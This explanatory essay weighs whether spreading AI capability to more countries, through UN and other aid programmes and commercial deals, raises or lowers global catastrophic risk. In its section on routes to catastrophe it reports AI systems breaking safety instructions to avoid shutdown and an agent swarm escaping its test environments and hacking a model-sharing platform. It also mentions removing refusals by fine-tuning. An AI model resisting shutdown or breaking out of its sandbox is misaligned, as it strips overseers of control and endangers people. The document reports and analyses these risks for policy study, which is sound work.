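# Does spreading AI capability to more countries raise or lower global catastrophic risk?

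## What is being spread, and which catastrophes are at issue

Governments, development banks and the United Nations are paying to bring artificial intelligence (AI) to countries that have little of it. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. Generative AI produces text, images or code on request. The programmes aim to improve clinics, harvests, schools and public services, but people disagree about how they might affect the risk of a worldwide catastrophe. Some argue that spreading AI increases the number of actors who could cause one and puts powerful systems where oversight is weak. Others argue that it wins support for common rules, spreads the means of defence and removes reasons to race.

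Diffusion is a neutral term for the spread of AI to more countries and users, by any route. Proliferation is a narrower term for the spread of AI capability that someone could use to cause mass harm. The spread of a phone app that advises farmers on planting dates is only diffusion, whereas the spread of a model that can plan an attack on a national power grid is both.

### What counts as a global catastrophe

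A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide. The term has no exact boundary. A common starting point is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book of essays edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic that covers subjects from nuclear war and biological weapons to totalitarianism and general artificial intelligence. The editors set a rough threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which Baum (2009) cites in a review of the book. Existential risks are a subset that includes only human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

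The threshold measures only a catastrophe's size, while the verbal definition also requires wide reach, so an event can meet the first without meeting the second. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people, well over 10 million, but it did not reach the Americas. The difference probably matters less with AI, since software and pathogens both cross borders easily.

Most of the harm AI does today falls far short of either test. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The example comes from the Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts. Such errors can kill patients and are far more likely than any global disaster, but they stay local, and a health ministry can find and fix them. A local harm bears on catastrophic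 risk only if it can grow, as when malicious code written against one hospital spreads to thousands.

Very unlikely events can still pose a serious risk, because risk is usually defined, as Baum notes, as probability multiplied by magnitude. If an event would kill 10 million people, a programme that raises or lowers its probability by one in 100,000 changes the expected number of deaths by 100. Shifts of that size matter, but nobody can measure them from past records because the events in question have not happened. Much of the disagreement about diffusion comes from this.

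### Five levels of access

"Giving a country AI" can mean very different things. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises a later brief in which the Scientific Panel distinguishes countries that use existing systems, countries that run or adapt openly available models, and countries that build their own. Splitting these options further gives five levels.

The lowest is using a hosted model. The model stays on the provider's computers and people reach it through a website or an app, as when a clinic asks ChatGPT to summarise a patient's notes. Every request passes through the provider, which can therefore close accounts and apply safeguards against harmful use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, and checks on who the customer is. These measures don't stop all misuse. The Scientific Panel rates developers' ability to limit misuse as highest for closed models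 of this sort, "but currently insufficient", and finds that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English.

Running a downloaded model is the next level. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's supervision. A ministry can install DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, on its own servers and keep citizens' records in the building. The ministry needs compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, but far less than the developer used for training.

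A country can also adapt such a model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Developers in the Global South have tuned open-weight models to predict crop yields and to read medical images at the point of care. Costs can be modest. According to the Panel's brief, as Xinhua reports it, rented compute and well-chosen local data are enough to adapt a language model.

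Training a modest model from scratch requires much more: engineers who have done it before, a large body of data and a cluster of specialised chips. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon is one example, which the Scientific Panel lists alongside efforts in India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. A country that trains its own model gains a say over the data, the languages and the design.

Training frontier models is the top level of AI capability. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. One example was Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had in restricted release in the spring of 2026. Very few countries are in a position to try to train such a model. According to the Panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China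 held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

Each level takes more money and skill than the one before, but the danger does not rise in the same order. Outside control falls most sharply at an early step, from hosted models to downloaded ones, because the provider can no longer see what people do with the model. A country that then spends heavily to train its own model may end up with one that is weaker, and less useful to an attacker, than a model any of its citizens could have downloaded in an afternoon.

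### Four routes to catastrophe

The easiest route to picture is deliberate misuse, in which someone uses AI to do mass harm they could not otherwise have done, most plausibly through a cyberattack on systems that keep people alive or through a biological weapon. The Scientific Panel warns that advanced AI abilities may let novices act in both fields. It has concrete evidence for the cyber risk. In tests in spring 2026, a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. A defender with the same model can find and repair the flaw. In biology, studies show that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but the Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the actual extent of the danger.

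Loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that nobody intended and people cannot stop or correct them, does not require a malicious actor. According to the Panel, reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems do not yet exist, and in laboratory settings AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The episode was not a catastrophe, but it shows the first steps towards loss of control occurring outside the laboratory.

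Conflict between states is a third possibility. AI may make weapons deadlier or make a government fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Both sides may also skip safety work to stay ahead, which would make loss of control more likely. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told world leaders that they could not afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

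Another catastrophe is extreme concentration of power, in which a company, a government or a small group gains so much power from AI that nobody else can hold it to account or remove it. This could happen without any deaths, so the threshold of 10 million deaths fits it poorly. But a lasting worldwide tyranny would plainly do serious damage to human well-being, and the 2008 book already covered totalitarianism. The Scientific Panel writes of "authoritarian capture". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Guterres describing a shift of power from states "to a small number of companies and persons".

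Misuse tends to grow as more people hold a dangerous capability, but concentration of power falls. A policy that changes the number of holders will therefore often reduce one risk while increasing the other.

Suppose a government rents a hosted model from a foreign company, and a donor helps it install an open-weight model instead. Because no outsider controls the new copy, the company can no longer cut the government off, whether for its own reasons or under pressure from its home state. This makes the government less dependent and slightly reduces the power that a few firms and countries hold over the rest. But it also means the company can no longer watch for abuse. An official, a contractor or a thief who gets access to the copy can fine-tune it to remove its refusals without the developer knowing. The Scientific Panel describes both effects, saying that the producer of an open-weight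 model cannot revoke access, monitor use or intervene.

### Compared with what?

Whether that transfer was a good idea depends on what would have happened otherwise. The quantity at issue is a difference:

*change in risk = risk with the transfer − risk without the transfer*

taken over all four routes together. With invented figures: if a programme raises the yearly chance of catastrophe through misuse by two in a million, and lowers the chance through conflict by three in a million, then it has made the world slightly safer, although anyone who looked only at misuse would condemn it. (Simple addition of this kind is itself a rough approximation, since one route can lead into another.) Nobody has real figures of this sort.

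The term after the minus sign is easy to get wrong because things would also change without the transfer. The government in the example might have kept renting. It might have downloaded the same model a year later with its own money, in which case the donor has changed little except the date. Or it might have accepted a similar system from another supplier that required no safety testing, in which case the donor's programme, if it included testing, could lower even the risk of misuse. The same comparison applies to benefits, so goodwill or better defences that would have come anyway don't count. The established term for the risk that a programme adds to what would exist without it is marginal risk.

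### How the question reached the United Nations

The UN's serious work on AI began with the complaint that most countries had no voice in it. In October 2023 the UN formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group examined seven prominent AI agreements and declarations from outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich, were party to all of them, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group, were party to none. The Advisory Body argued that rules must be global to prevent "AI arms races". Its recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund to help countries build AI capacity.

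All three proposals moved forward, at different speeds. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance capacity-building, taking the proposed fund into account. Capacity-building is aid that gives a country skills, compute, data, models or institutions for AI. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks this request, lists the resulting report as submitted, but submitting a report does not create or finance the fund. The General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. The Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

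The Global Dialogue met in Geneva days later, with about 1,500 delegates. Its four themes covered capacity-building and the AI divide as well as safe and trustworthy AI, according to *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), from the Chinese business site 每经网. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI before. But when the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

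On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), more than 250 people took part, and the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, held that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made a similar point by citing World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

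At the summit, Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". The organisers kept military uses off the agenda, which excluded much of the risk that AI could contribute to a catastrophe through conflict between states.

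The Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs, to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such a pool might let its members adapt open-weight models and perhaps train small ones, but it would not bring them close to the frontier.

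## What AI development aid transfers

Most AI development aid helps countries use or adapt existing models. Little of it helps anyone train a new one, and none of the programmes described here would bring a poor country near the frontier. The concern that many more states will train frontier models therefore barely applies to a project that gives nurses a diagnostic app. Aid is more relevant to the concern that someone will abuse an unsupervised copy of an open-weight model, because some projects would install such copies.

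### The UN's plan

The UN's plan for AI aid is *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). Member states asked for it in the Global Digital Compact, and Guterres sent it to the General Assembly in July 2025. It sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" according to their compute, data, skilled workers, international ties, national strategy and digital economy.

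| Tier | What a country typically has |
|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Usually no national AI strategy; unreliable power and internet; few experts; little usable data |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Often a strategy; basic compute in universities or government; pilot projects in health, education and farming |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or high-performance cluster; some start-ups; more systematic use of AI |
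| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use across public services and business; national computing platforms; a skilled workforce |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own large general-purpose models; leading research; a lot of domestic compute |

The tiers describe whole countries, while the levels of access describe what someone does with a model, so the two scales don't correspond exactly. A student in a tier 0 country can use ChatGPT today, and one with a good laptop can run a small open-weight model. The country lacks the equipment and institutions to do such things reliably on a larger scale, such as across a network of hospitals. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

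Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with countries in tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1, because private investors see too little return there. The fund would aim to give each country a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity: enough compute, data and skills to begin experimenting, the ability to reuse models that others have trained, a national strategy, and a part in international work on AI. The proposed compute for the bottom two tiers is modest, with a small amount of local hardware supplemented by cloud computing rented over the internet. That would be enough for a ministry of agriculture to fine-tune an open-weight model on local crop records and try it out with farmers.

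Guterres recommends that local developers adapt open and shared models, because training a model from scratch is slow and expensive, and commercial models often carry large licence fees. Training large models appears as a goal only in the step from tier 3 to tier 4.

The preference for open models also affects safety, because a ministry's own copy runs outside the developer's safeguards. The fund could also pay for hosted models, and the split between the two would probably affect misuse more than total spending would.

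The plan provides for oversight, but rather vaguely. The minimum capacity is meant partly to give legislators and regulators the knowledge to write effective rules. But in the steps between tiers, the security of information systems first appears in the move to tier 3, and laws to manage "existing and emerging risks" first appear in the move to tier 4. By then a country has been running and adapting models for years. Guterres also recommends an annual public report on the fund's results, covering AI capability, AI use and their effects on development, but he does not list misuse or security breaches among the things the report should track.

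### The fund in late 2026

The 2025 plan called for an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres settled on $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations, 2026). That July he told the Geneva dialogue that he would "shortly" send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Eleven days later, in a Shanghai speech published as *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), he again promised them "soon".

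As of early December 2026, the fund does not appear to exist, and there is no sign of large pledges to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, according to allAfrica, so his successor will probably have to raise the money. A smaller scheme has moved faster. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres to a UN-supported network that will share knowledge about AI and widen access to capacity-building.

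All funding in the plan is voluntary. Governments and foundations would supply the core, and Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions. He cites the precedent of an airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised a little over $2.5 billion since 2006, and at that pace the AI fund would need more than two decades to reach its target.

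Some announcements involve larger sums. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent. But according to the United Nations plan, many such announcements remain preliminary, and several came without a clear source of money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 of the continent's countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing. The total of these announcements is therefore not a reliable measure of the AI capability that poor countries will receive.

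### What $3 billion would buy

The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked, or are small island states. Dividing $3 billion equally among them would give each about $33 million, or $8 million to $16 million a year over the plan's two to four years. With only $1 billion, each would get about $11 million in total. However, the plan is for "a cohort of countries", not necessarily all 92. If a $3 billion fund chose 30 of them, each could get $100 million.

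Training a frontier model costs far more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They counted electricity and hardware depreciation, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A country's $33 million is about a thirtieth of that.

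Data centres cost even more. Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank, planned in 2025 to spend $500 billion on ten gigawatts of capacity, or roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. A single one-gigawatt site would cost as much as 1,500 of the country shares, and the entire UN fund would pay for 6% of it. In his Geneva speech, Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at close to half a trillion dollars. At that rate, investors spend $3 billion, the size of the UN fund, in a little over two days.

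These comparisons rule out training a frontier model, but not every kind of training. DeepSeek put the cost of renting chips for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million. At that price, a $33 million share would pay for five such runs. But the price excludes salaries, data and earlier experiments, which a country starting from nothing would find much harder to supply than the chips. The government also has little reason to try unless it wants control over its data or a model that handles a neglected language, since V3 is free to download and better open-weight models have followed.

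Some of the money would go on hardware. A country that spent a third of its share on AI processors, at roughly $40,000 each, would get about 275. That is enough to fine-tune open-weight models and run them for a university or several ministries, which would be a large change for many recipients. In July 2025 Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that all of Africa had fewer than 1,000 GPUs for training AI models (China Daily, 2025). But 275 is far fewer than the 100,000 in the first phase of Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis in 2024.

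### What existing programmes pay for

The programmes below do not publish budgets broken down into spending on adoption, adaptation, model training and oversight. Their activities give a fair idea of the balance, but any percentages are rough at best.

The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. According to UNDP (2026), it aims for $1 billion a year for ten years, beginning with five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. Split equally among twenty countries, that would be $50 million each per year, well above an equal share of the UN fund. But the money would come more from investment the partners hope to attract than from grants. They speak of "orchestrating" it, and say that much of the capital already exists among governments, development lenders and private investors. Their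 own work is to find promising uses of AI in each country, prepare projects for financing, and bring investors together.

The initiative's examples are all applied: spoken advice for farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders, maintenance systems for factories, and support for clinical decisions in local health centres. Most of this is adoption, though the language work probably needs some adaptation. UNDP names no projects to train large models or to test models for dangerous abilities.

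China's programme transfers skills. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China pledged 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries over five years (富博, 2026, *New AI initiatives create 'window of opportunity' for developing countries*). The pledge came a day after 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new China-backed AI cooperation organisation. A thousand places a year is a small number for the whole developing world, and whether graduates use models, adapt them or regulate them depends on what the courses teach. China's larger contribution may be its open-weight models, which foreign governments can download without applying to any aid agency. In Shanghai, Guterres called the country's open-source strategy "an enormous global success".

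The United States has two different schemes. The earlier one, a partnership between the government and technology companies, offered courses and credits for hosted services. Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap* lists $120 million from Google for AI education, $10 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business and $1 million in access to Anthropic's Claude. About 92% of that total was for education and the rest for access. Amazon's credits could also pay for adapting a model, since its customers can rent processors as well as finished AI services.

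The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes trade. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Federal loans and guarantees are available to support sales. Every package includes security, unlike most aid programmes, but the order doesn't specify what share of the package security should make up. A buyer who gets enough hardware could also use it to train models as well as run them.

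Germany's development agency offers a five-part course that is a rare example of aid mainly for oversight. It teaches officials to assess the effects of algorithms, write rules for buying AI systems and set up supervised trials of new ones. Guterres reports in the United Nations plan that over 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure is hard to interpret because no official carries out a national strategy alone, and the plan includes no comparison with countries that sent nobody.

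| Programme | Main level of access | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN Global Fund for AI | Using, running and adapting models | Mostly adoption and adaptation, with some policy work; no fixed split |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Using models, with some adaptation | Almost all adoption, judging by its examples |
| China's 5,000 places | Depends on the course | All skills |
| Earlier US partnership with companies | Using hosted models and cloud services | About 92% courses and 8% access, by the sums listed above |
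| American AI Exports Program | Any level, depending on the hardware | Trade in complete systems, including security; no fixed split |
| German course for officials | None directly | Almost all oversight |

Many recipients want more than access to AI. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that developing countries could become dependent on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. The co-chairs' summary of the July dialogue stressed that countries need the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as use it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

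Those are separate abilities, and a country can acquire the last without making much progress on the first. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of the Scientific Panel's November brief, says that evaluation sets made with native speakers let a country check how a model performs in its own language. A health ministry could use such a set to catch dangerous translations before patients see them. It would need linguists, doctors and access to the model, but no large computing cluster. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon takes scarcer expertise, and none of these programmes clearly pays for it.

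### Aid that reaches further

Shared computing could take countries further than separate national projects. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of GPUs, but these are still only an idea, and Xinhua reports no size or budget for them. If ten countries each put a third of a $33 million share into a pool, they would have about 2,750 processors, more than the 2,048 on which DeepSeek trained V3. With enough skilled people, such a pool could in principle produce a model that would have been close to the frontier in late 2024, though it would be far behind by the standards of December 2026. A pool also needs only one operator to check who is using the machines and for what, instead of the ten that separate clusters would need.

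The UN plan includes an option for bigger hardware. Guterres suggests "AI development bonds", modelled on a scheme that funds vaccines. Donor governments make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and the programme gets the money at once. The vaccine scheme nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, in its first five years. Guterres considers the method particularly suitable for data centres, which need a lot of money upfront. A bond-funded data centre could do much more than the small local installations he has in mind for tier 0.

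Skills are harder to limit to one level of access. An engineer who learns to fine-tune a crop model learns to prepare data, run a job across many processors and measure the result. Training a model from scratch requires the same skills. The engineer could also use them to remove a model's refusals, or to test models for that weakness as part of a national team. Some engineers will leave for better-paid jobs abroad, perhaps at the companies that build frontier models, and the UN plan suggests incentives for graduates to stay. Aid agencies can choose what to teach but have little control over where the knowledge goes. However, a few thousand course places won't by themselves create a new frontier developer.

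Large transfers of compute are mostly commercial. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced plans with several partners for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. At Stargate's rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the project would cost more than sixteen times the proposed UN fund. The buyers in such deals are rich states and companies, and because the chips are American, the United States can block a sale through its export controls. If AI capability near the frontier spreads to new countries in the next few years, it will most likely be through these deals, and a development bank will not affect that spread by refusing to fund a farming app.

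## The case that wider diffusion raises the risk

The main argument against wider diffusion is that it leaves more people and organisations able to cause a catastrophe. The more there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will, whether through malice, carelessness or an honest mistake. The argument applies to both aid programmes and commercial deals, although they transfer different things.

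### The many-actors argument

Suppose that n actors each have the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that what one does has no bearing on the others. An actor can be a person, a company, a government agency or an armed group. Each gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

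*total yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

The table uses an invented p of 1 in 10,000.

| Number of actors | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

No single actor here looks very dangerous, since each would take 10,000 years on average to cause a catastrophe, but the risk adds up across many actors. As long as the total annual risk is small, it is close to the number of actors times the annual risk from each (n × p), so doubling the number of actors raises it about as much as doubling the risk from every existing actor.

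The argument applies to loss of control as well as misuse, because one developer's runaway system could endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that "all it takes is one loss of control event to jeopardize human security."

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have removed those materials from the world, and sooner or later people with grudges or delusions would have destroyed many cities. Bostrom writes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, and only nine states have such weapons.

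Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly today's, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. This is far above the threshold for a global catastrophe, which is 10 million deaths.

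Bostrom calls the few people who would use a doomsday weapon if they had one the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Almost none of them can get such a weapon now, so the danger depends on how many people are both willing and able. At a rate of one in a million, if 1,000 people chosen at random could build a doomsday weapon, the chance that any of them belonged to the residual would be about 0.1%. If 10 million people could build one, about ten of them would belong to the residual.

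The risk from spreading a technology depends as much on how destructive it is as on how easy it is to use. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear device that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities might survive in such a world. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. This is one reason opponents of proliferation worry so much about AI that helps with biology.

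The number of actors matters less for some other dangers Bostrom describes. For example, if a new weapon greatly favors whichever superpower strikes first, two actors are enough for a disaster. Spreading AI to more countries would do little to change that danger directly.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing small groups doing more damage over time. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who is concerned with technology that may not exist yet, but it means history provides no reliable estimate of p.

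### The unilateralist's curse

A group of actors can also cause a disaster even when all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Each nation weighs the benefits and harms for the whole world. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, lowering the global temperature by almost a degree. The most optimistic nation has decided for everyone, and its estimate is the most likely to be too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes a similar problem in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much.

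Bostrom and colleagues model this by giving each actor an estimate of the action's value, equal to the true value plus a random error. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does so, by the same formula as before, is about 50% with four actors and 97% with twenty.

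If twenty developers each had a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and nineteen kept theirs private, the twentieth could still make the capability available to everyone by publishing its model's weights. Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

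Actors can reduce the problem by demanding stronger evidence as their number grows, or by accepting a group decision such as a majority vote. Better information also helps. In the model, if good safety testing halved the typical error in each actor's estimate, the chance that at least one of four actors would wrongly go ahead would fall from 50% to about 9%. The curse is therefore a reason both to help countries test AI systems and to limit how many hold dangerous ones.

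The main objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better. The historical record also includes only acts that civilisation survived, so it is a poor guide to decisions that could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

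### A nonproliferation programme

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains the most detailed proposal for keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Such threats may not restrain terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call "rogue actors", so they want to limit what those actors can do.

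People who make this case think that technologies with both civilian and military uses should spread widely if they favour defenders, and that governments should restrict them if they favour attackers and the harm could become catastrophic. They would restrict AI for biology and for attacks on critical infrastructure, because a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and the operators of power and water systems often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years.

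The first part of Hendrycks and colleagues' three-part programme is compute security. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they should be. Chips could also estimate their location from signal delays, accurately enough to identify the country, and shut down if someone had smuggled them abroad. A ministry could still spend aid money on 275 processors, but it would have to account for them afterwards.

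Hendrycks and colleagues want information security that prevents well-funded terrorists from stealing model weights and research secrets, and prevents leaks by insiders who believe that all AI should be free. They consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. They fear public release more than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can take published weights back. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as expert-level virology.

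The third part, AI security, concerns safeguards on systems that the public can use. With customer checks, a virologist with a legitimate need could get access that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if someone used their systems to do great harm.

Most of the aid projects described earlier could continue under these rules. The rules would conflict with the UN plan's preference for open models only if those models crossed the proposed threshold, which could happen soon or may already have happened. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues reported that some leading systems without biological safeguards had outperformed experts on numerous virology tests. The ban would also have to bind every capable developer, because a single release would defeat it.

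Chip controls also weaken over time because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that training costs at a fixed level of capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. A control that stops a group from training a frontier model today may not stop it from training an equally capable model in 2031. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, takes this as a reason to use the delay that controls create to prepare for wide availability.

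Some people who share the fear of terrorism also criticize the comparison with uranium. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese experts, Zheng Lefeng points out that models, data and computing power are already spread across civilian life, often beyond effective state oversight. Zheng recommends preventing the most catastrophic uses and avoiding "comprehensive technology denial regimes".

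### Why more developers make a halt harder

A separate argument concerns the ability to halt AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, expect that AI far more capable than people would by default escape human control. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide if leaders decide they must. The halt could last for decades.

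They argue that proliferation makes this harder because it "increases the number of actors who can do frontier AI development". The new developers needn't intend harm. The systems that spread needn't be weapons either, since a model that helps with AI research could bring another group to the frontier.

A halt works only if every capable developer complies, which makes it the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all comply is then 90% with two developers, 77% with five and 36% with twenty. In practice, each developer's decision would depend partly on what the others did, and one holdout might lead the rest to resume.

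Even a few new developers at the frontier could make AI development harder to halt. Since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, an agreement between those two could stop most frontier training for a while. Barnett and Scher suggest that a short pause might even begin in the United States alone if its lead were large enough, but they think a lasting halt would have to be global. They leave open what level of proliferation would make an Off Switch infeasible.

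They don't conclude that the world would be safest with a single developer. If the US government raced to build superintelligence and kept it from everyone else, they think the risk of misuse would be low, but the risks of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule would be high. The argument matters much less to people who think a halt is unnecessary, or that governments would never agree to one.

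### Weak oversight

So far every actor has had the same p, but some are surely more dangerous than others. Suppose that 100 well-supervised actors each have a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1%. Ten poorly supervised actors with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each would add as much risk as the first hundred, bringing the total to almost 2%.

Critics of diffusion fear that aid will add actors of the second kind. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings essays, writes that many developing countries lack the regulatory and enforcement capacity to respond effectively to AI-enabled crime. A third contributor, Kyle Chan, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious groups look for the least restrictive systems. If a terrorist in a strict country can rent an unmonitored model hosted in a lax one, the lax country's rules can endanger people elsewhere.

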